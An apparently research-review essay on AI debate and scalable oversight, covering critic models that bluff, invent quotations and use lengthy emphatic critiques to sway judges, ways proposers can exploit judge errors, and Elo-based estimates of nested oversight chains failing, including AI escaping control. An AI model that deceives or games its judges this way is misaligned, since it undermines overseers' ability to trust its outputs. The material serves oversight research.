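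These results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems were nearly too easy for these models, which may have pushed the critic toward bluffing. If the judge never made a mistake, the critic would win only when the proposal was wrong, which is 40% of the time against a proposer that is right 60% of the time, and 10% against one that is right 90% of the time. Any further reward has to come from discrediting correct proposals, so as the proposer improves, more of the critic's possible reward depends on misleading the judge.

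### The advantage of speaking last

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game more than the models. The rules reward the critic for getting proposals rejected, not for being honest. It also speaks last in both versions, so it can fit its attack to what the proposer has already written.

An invented example shows how much the order can matter. The proposer can write a short or long solution, and the critic can object that steps are missing or that the argument is too convoluted to trust. The table gives the judge's acceptance rate.

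| | Critic objects that steps are missing | Critic objects that the argument is convoluted |
|---|---|---|
| Short solution | 20% | 80% |
| Long solution | 80% | 20% |

A critic that has read the solution picks the objection that fits, so the judge accepts only 20% of solutions. If both players had to commit at the same time, each would do best to choose at random, and the judge would accept 50%. Neither result depends on whether the solution is correct.

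Wells and colleagues suggest having both players submit their final statements simultaneously, or heavily penalizing the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. They don't know whether such changes would make the protocol robust or whether subtler failures would replace the ones they fixed. In DeepMind's runs with a rebuttal, the proposer had the last word, which may partly explain why the weakened judge was more reliable than with a critique alone.

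### What word limits achieve and what they cost

DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favor longer text. The researchers think that, at least with current models and protocols, players in debate training will exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

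To remedy this, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess, but its private reasoning had no limit. Under all three limits, the ordinary judge stayed reliable and the proposer's accuracy remained stable. At 150 words, however, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game.

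DeepMind's main result, that a critic kept the judge reliable, therefore depends on a word limit that the experimenters found by trial. They tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so the length at which the critic starts to exploit the judge is unknown, and it could differ for another judge or kind of task. A developer without an answer key might not notice the exploitation, because a critic that wins nearly every debate could be facing bad proposals or fooling the judge.

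The limits also restrict honest criticism. The critique that exposed the impossible cubic equation in DeepMind's example needed fewer than 100 words because the solution depended on one false assumption. A flaw in a long program or a research report might take a page to explain. Kenton and colleagues accept that the limits may block some substantive critiques, so that subtle errors are missed.

Kenton and colleagues found that training produced the same behavior whether or not the prompt told the critic to be honest. One version called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Under both, the critic pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles won some of the judge's eight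 votes but rarely a majority.

In one debate, the proposer had to find every x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. It correctly answered 64 and 1/4, after separately ruling out the case where the first term is zero. The critic called this check contradictory. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

The weakened judge was much easier to mislead. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and often persuaded the judge. Debate with this judge therefore shifted some of the exploitation to the critic. With the ordinary judge and a word limit, the critic used similar tactics, but the judge remained reliable overall.

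### Whether a dishonest critic can still teach the proposer

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind reply that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter. Developers keep only the proposer's first answer, so the team would count even the critic's lies as the protocol working correctly. They concede that their critic fell short of the defense attorney they had in mind and made what they call "silly, surface level attempts" to sway the judge.

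This reply works if the judge's verdicts still favor correct answers over wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a simple test for this. In terms of rejection rates, it is

J = share of wrong answers rejected − share of correct answers rejected

which equals the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In their model of GRPO, the proposer learns if J is above zero, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is below zero. They checked this by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs while randomly corrupting its rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

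Suppose a proposer is right 60% of the time. The table compares four invented situations.

| Situation | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | J | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 70% |
| Harsh critic | 70% | 95% | 0.25 | 56% |
| Critic that always wins | 100% | 100% | 0 | 40% |
| Critic that does better against correct answers | 80% | 60% | −0.20 | 36% |

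The harsh critic makes the judge far less accurate, but J hardly changes. The judge now accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, or 20% of all answers. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so correct answers score on average 0.10 above the group mean and wrong ones 0.15 below it. Training still makes correct answers more common, even though the judge rejects most of them.

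This probably explains how the proposer in Wells and colleagues' experiment kept improving while its judge deteriorated. It also fits DeepMind's test, in which the proposer still reached about its usual peak accuracy even though the critic was told to mislead the weakened judge.

A harsh critic makes the judge accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. Some evidence suggests that rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Rad and colleagues held J at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 if most of the errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 if most were acceptances of wrong ones. With accurate rewards, it scored 20.8.

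*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both of the checker's error rates in another programming experiment. The peak score was 0.896 when the checker rejected half of the correct programs and accepted 5% of the wrong ones, and 0.878 with those rates reversed. With both rates at 5%, it was 0.892. The worst result was 0.781, with both rates at 50%, which makes J zero. But according to the paper, these differences don't establish that one kind of error is generally less harmful.

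### Where the reply breaks down

A positive J isn't enough if the judge rejects almost everything. If it rejects 96% of correct answers and 99% of wrong ones, J is 0.03 and the judge accepts only 2.8% of all answers. About 80% of groups of eight answers then contain no accepted answer, and the proposer learns nothing from those groups. Under the harsh critic in the table, about 17% of groups contain no accepted answer.

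A more serious difficulty is that J treats all wrong answers alike. As Gupta and Joshi explain, the formula assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, which isn't true of errors that a proposer can learn to cause. Suppose the judge accepts one rare kind of wrong answer 60% of the time, with or without a critic. Without a critic, the judge accepts 78% of all answers, so this kind scores below average and training discourages it. With the harsh critic, the average falls to 20%, so the same wrong answer scores 0.40 above average, while correct answers score only 0.10 above. A harsh critic can therefore turn a wrong answer that training would otherwise discourage into the proposer's best strategy, although J has barely changed.

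J could even become negative if correct answers gave the critic more to attack. In the logarithm problem, the critic attacked a check that a less careful solution would have left out. The critic did not fool that judge, but a proposer facing a weaker judge might learn to omit such checks.

The DeepMind team also can't completely discard the critic, because it shares weights with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues support debate largely because rewarding a model for getting around the user's intentions could make it more willing to misbehave in general. Training a critic to invent quotations might have the same effect. Separate weights would reduce this risk but double the memory needed for the players. The team also suggests occasionally running full debates after training to catch bad behavior. A critic that condemns everything would be of little use for this.

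### Whether the critic needs training at all

If training teaches the critic to bluff, developers could train only the proposer and leave the critic as it was. Gould and colleagues, from the research group Arcadia Alignment, examined this with a form of best-of-n that lets experimenters optimize each player separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that a solution was correct. The selection is nested:

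1. For each solution, draw m critiques and keep the one that lowers the judge's score the most.
2. Use the average score from this procedure as the solution's value.
3. Draw n solutions and keep the one with the highest value.

A larger m makes the critic stronger without changing the proposer. With m = 1, the critic is unoptimized, and a solution's value is its average score over all its critiques. An invented example with two solutions shows why a stronger critic might help.

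| | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Score after critique 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| Correct solution | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

With an unoptimized critic, the wrong solution scores slightly higher than the correct one. A critic that always finds its strongest attack puts the correct solution ahead, because it finds the only critique that exposes the error. But if a good bluff had lowered the correct solution's score to 0.1, selecting the strongest attack would have caused the right answer to be discarded.

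Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. An unoptimized critic reduced overfitting to the judge on programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer an equivalent number of extra thinking tokens, but on Lean proofs the extra thinking worked better.

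Optimizing the critic made almost no difference on average. It helped on some programming problems, where the optimized critic was better at finding an input on which the program failed. In one problem, a walker starts at the center of a tree with N arms of length M and moves at random until it has visited every point. The program has to compute the average number of moves. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which fit the only sample it had checked.

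For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a score of 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the score fell to 0. The true average is 5, because the walker reaches one end in one move and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The stronger critique therefore reached the right conclusion from a wrong number. The proposer benefits from this verdict, but the judge evidently didn't catch the mistake, and it might have accepted an equally faulty calculation against a correct program.

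Gould and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether optimizing the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. The main experiments used only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the researchers selected more heavily from a fixed set of critiques. Sonnet also wrote its critiques without private reasoning, so a critique might raise several false objections before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. Several ordinary critiques may therefore help more than one highly optimized critique.

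### Why DeepMind's frozen critics did no better than the baseline

In DeepMind's preliminary training runs, by contrast, debates with frozen critics did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

The most likely explanation is how much the proposer could learn. A judge with a frozen critic is still a fixed source of reward, and a proposer in reinforcement learning has the whole run to find errors that get past both and reuse them on other problems. Best-of-n allows much less of this because it doesn't train the proposer. A frozen critic could therefore look sufficient under best-of-n but fail later in training. Gould and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that optimizing the critic may help only once the proposer begins to exploit the frozen one.

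This would explain why a frozen critic stops helping, but not why one never helps. The critics may also have started out differently. DeepMind's critic often conceded early in training, whereas Gould and colleagues prompted theirs never to concede. A frozen critic that began like DeepMind's would go on conceding, and each mistaken concession encourages the judge to accept a wrong answer.

The frozen critics may also have been no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If so, the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate wouldn't help. DeepMind's ordinary judge could reason at length, while the main judge in the best-of-n experiments answered with a single word. But Gould and colleagues reached similar conclusions on programming problems when they let the judge reason, so this difference between the judges is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

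A trained critic can clearly outperform a fixed one if it isn't rewarded for inventing faults. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to name one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external checker tested the claim, and the critic earned a reward only if the fault was real. In eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with more than five times as many checks.

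Bluffing may therefore come from rewarding the critic for the verdict on the whole answer, whether or not its objection is true. But Wu and colleagues were able to check objections by consulting Wikipedia or running a program. In self-play without such checks, the judge would have to test the objections itself, and a weak judge could do that only if the critic had to make narrow enough claims. Such a judge might be able to test "this input makes the program fail", but "this proof is incomplete" is almost as hard to judge as the proof itself.

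## Whether a chain of judges can keep each gap small

DeepMind's critic helped a judge train a player that ended up about 8 points ahead of the judge, and no experiment has shown that debate training works across a much larger gap. Developers might avoid larger gaps by having one model judge a slightly more capable one, which could then judge the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted model, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer in the next step.

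Burns and colleagues trace the idea to proposals that Christiano made from 2018 onward. Leike and colleagues also proposed a version in 2018, called recursive reward modeling. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, models learn to predict human preferences and then give feedback to other models, so that increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly capable systems.

If each generation of models supplies the reward for the next, as Kenton and colleagues expect, people would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the protocol instead of grading individual answers.

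### The chance that every step succeeds

Engels and colleagues model the chain using Elo ratings and their three-part curves, which relate general ability to skill at an oversight game. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pⱼ is the overseer's chance of winning at step j. The n steps divide the total gap in general ability, Δ, into equal parts. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles (both slopes are 1), the overseer has the same chance at every step, and

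P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − Δ + Δ/n) / 400))]ⁿ

D is the final model's rating at evading oversight minus the first overseer's rating at overseeing.

Suppose Δ is 400 and D is 0. The final model is 400 points more capable in general, but it and the first overseer have equal ratings at the game. This game favors overseers, because an overseer would lead an opponent of its own general ability by 400 points. Each step gives up 400/n points of that lead. With two steps:

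lead = 400 − 400/2 = 200

chance per step = 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 0.76

P = 0.76² = 0.58

The last column of the table shows the same gap in a game that favors neither side, where D is 400.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance per step | Chance for the whole chain | Whole chain, if the game favors neither side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% | 6% |
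| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 360 | 89% | 31% | under 0.1% |

Adding steps narrows each gap, but beyond two steps the extra chances to fail outweigh that benefit. However small the steps become, the overseer's lead never exceeds 400 points, so it still loses at least one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best in the game that favors neither side, where every added step makes oversight worse. Their calculations suggest that a single step is also best in games that favor the model being overseen. When a game strongly favors the overseer, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, where Δ is the gap. That is about 2 steps for a gap of 400 and 9 for a gap of 1,500.

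A chain therefore helps only if an overseer has an advantage over a model of equal ability. A judge working alone may not have one, since Zhou's player exploited a judge that was the same model. The advantage might come from a good critic, or from a task where checking is much easier than solving.

### What the estimated success rates mean

Engels and colleagues also applied the formula to the curves they had fitted for their four games, choosing the best number of steps for each. These are the estimates for a gap of 400 points:

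| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fall as the final model becomes more capable. According to the blog version by Engels and colleagues, success is very unlikely beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. Debate is an exception in the paper, where its curve levels off near 50%, because a judge that guesses wins half of all debates, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The 51.7% for debate is therefore little better than a single judge would get by guessing, and it doesn't show that debate is five times as safe as Wargames.

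Each of these percentages is the chance that an overseer wins one game, by siding with the right debater or catching a planted flaw. They don't give the chance that a chain of training runs will produce a trustworthy model, because even a small training run uses thousands of verdicts. The result of training also depends on which errors the judge makes. If they are random, a judge that is right 76% of the time can train a good player. But a player can learn to produce the answers a judge gets wrong, so even a judge that is right 99% of the time can fail. Nobody trained the models in these games against their overseers, so the results can't show which would happen.

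The percentages apply more naturally when one failure is enough to cause a disaster, such as an AI system escaping human control. Engels and colleagues compare them with safety standards for aircraft, which in the United States must have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. They also point out that the risk returns each time developers repeat the process. If each repetition has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of avoiding any failure drops below half after seven repetitions, or after 69 if the chance of failing is 1%.

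### Whether one step affects the next

Multiplying the chances assumes that the result of one step doesn't affect the next. Engels and colleagues accept that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors accumulate or partly cancel.

In the two-step chain, each overseer wins 76% of the time. If both overseers succeed and fail in the same cases, the chain succeeds 76% of the time instead of 58%. But if the first overseer misses some flaws even when it appears to succeed, and these flaws reduce the second overseer's chance of winning to 60%, the chain succeeds only 46% of the time, which is worse than using one step.

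Shared errors are more dangerous in training than this calculation suggests. Models often make the same mistakes, so a second-generation model might learn a kind of wrong answer that its judge accepts, and then accept it when judging the third generation. Under the formula, the chain fails as soon as one step fails, but a developer without an answer key might miss the failure and keep using the faulty judge.

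Human audits between generations could catch some of these errors, but they may not be reliable. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could unintentionally produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, because human judgment is systematically flawed on tasks that lack clear criteria. If the same is true of judging, audits would miss the errors that people and models share. However, this argument is about research agents and doesn't measure how often auditors miss a judge's errors.

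### Whether a better model is a better supervisor

The formula also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once another model has overseen it successfully. But catching a model that plants a flaw in a program doesn't change that model. Training has to make it trustworthy, and a model can get better at a task without getting better at supervising other models.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained chains of models, although the supervisors were teachers and not judges. In on-policy distillation, a student writes its own answers and a teacher supplies a reward for each token:

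reward = ln(teacher's probability for the token) − ln(student's probability for the token)

The student gets a larger reward for tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. Bao and colleagues first trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on math problems, with rewards based on the true answers. They then used it to teach larger models, either directly or through a chain of intermediate-sized models in which each student became the next teacher.

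| Student's parameters | Peak accuracy, taught directly | Peak accuracy, taught through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0% to 71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Three more chains with a different reward also did slightly worse than direct teaching. The intermediate teachers were more accurate than the original teacher but taught less effectively. In one chain, a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher solved 53.0% of the problems and the smallest model solved 39.8%, yet the 3-billion-parameter student learned less from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only part of what the first teacher learned.

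Intermediate models helped in the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, but chess was the only one of their tasks where larger students recovered less of the performance gap. A chain seems worthwhile only where the size of the gap is the problem. Much of the evidence on exploitation suggests that the judge's errors matter more, and smaller steps wouldn't remove those errors.

However, the losses in Bao and colleagues' chains were small. Four steps of distillation lowered the largest student's score by less than one point, and each result comes from a single run, so there is little sign that errors build up. But these chains had advantages that a chain of judges would lack. The first teacher had learned from true answers, and each stage passed on its best saved model. In runs where accuracy fell late in training, the teacher's reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward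 would have missed the best moment to stop.

### Whether judges stay accurate on newer models' answers

A judge's rating comes from contests with existing models, but in a chain it has to judge a model that is still in training. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges handle this kind of change by training them on answers from older, weaker models and then having them judge answers from newer, stronger ones.

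Most of their tests used competition math problems. The older models solved 17% to 26% of them and the newer ones 42% to 50%. For each problem, the judge read one correct and one wrong answer from the same model and had to choose the correct one. It saw each pair in both orders and scored a point only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The tests used the older and newer models' answers to the same problems, none of which the judge had seen in training.

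Singh and colleagues trained three judges with three methods each. Every judge did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the newer models' answers. The table shows results for the method that combined imitation of correct verdicts with direct preference optimization, along with the same models' scores before they were trained as judges.

| Judge | Untrained: older → newer answers | Trained on older answers: older → newer answers | Trained on newer answers: newer answers |
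|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 → 27.8 | 58.5 → 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 → 29.1 | 56.7 → 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 → 38.0 | 71.4 → 65.2 | 71.1 |

The untrained judges also did about 3 to 5 points worse on newer answers, so outdated training can't be the whole explanation. Stronger models' answers seem to be inherently harder to judge, which fits the earlier finding that strong players' mistakes are harder to detect. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the drop was smaller, at 0.1 to 1.8 points.

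Training new judges on the newer answers raised their scores on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points in math and by 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. Continuing to train existing judges helped less. By the raw scores, it improved three judges' results on newer answers by 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points, while judges trained from scratch on those answers by the same method gained 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. Singh and colleagues still describe continued training as a balanced way to adapt.

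Developers could tolerate a loss of a few points if they could keep replacing the judge. But Singh and colleagues trained their judges by using an answer key to sort good verdicts from bad ones. Without a key, the labels for a new judge might have to come from the old one, including its errors. Judges also usually scored lower on problems they hadn't trained on, in one case by 10 points. Developers often give a more capable player harder problems, so its judge may have to assess unfamiliar answers to unfamiliar problems.

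The answers in this study came from finished models that had never trained against these judges. The drop therefore measures how well judges evaluate a new model's answers before that model learns to exploit them.

### A chain with the answers held back

To test the proposal, researchers would have to train several generations of models on problems whose answers they know but don't use in training. They could take five models of increasing size from one family and compare three arrangements:

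- **Chain:** Each model trains on the verdicts of the model below it, then judges the model above it.
- **Single step:** The smallest model judges the largest one directly.
- **Chain with clean judges:** Each judge has learned from true answers instead of another judge's verdicts.

If small gaps are what matters, the largest model should end up more accurate in the chain than in the single step. Comparing the ordinary chain's judges with the clean judges would show how much harm inherited errors do. If only the judges in the ordinary chain accept more wrong answers with each generation, errors are accumulating.

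The researchers would need to fix the length of each training run in advance, without using the key to choose when to stop. They should run every arrangement with and without a critic, and use the key after each generation to check whether wrong answers that fooled an early judge reappear later. Having each model judge a copy of itself first would also help. If the copy can exploit the judge, the judge has no advantage at equal ability, and by Engels and colleagues' formula, adding steps to the chain would only add chances to fail.
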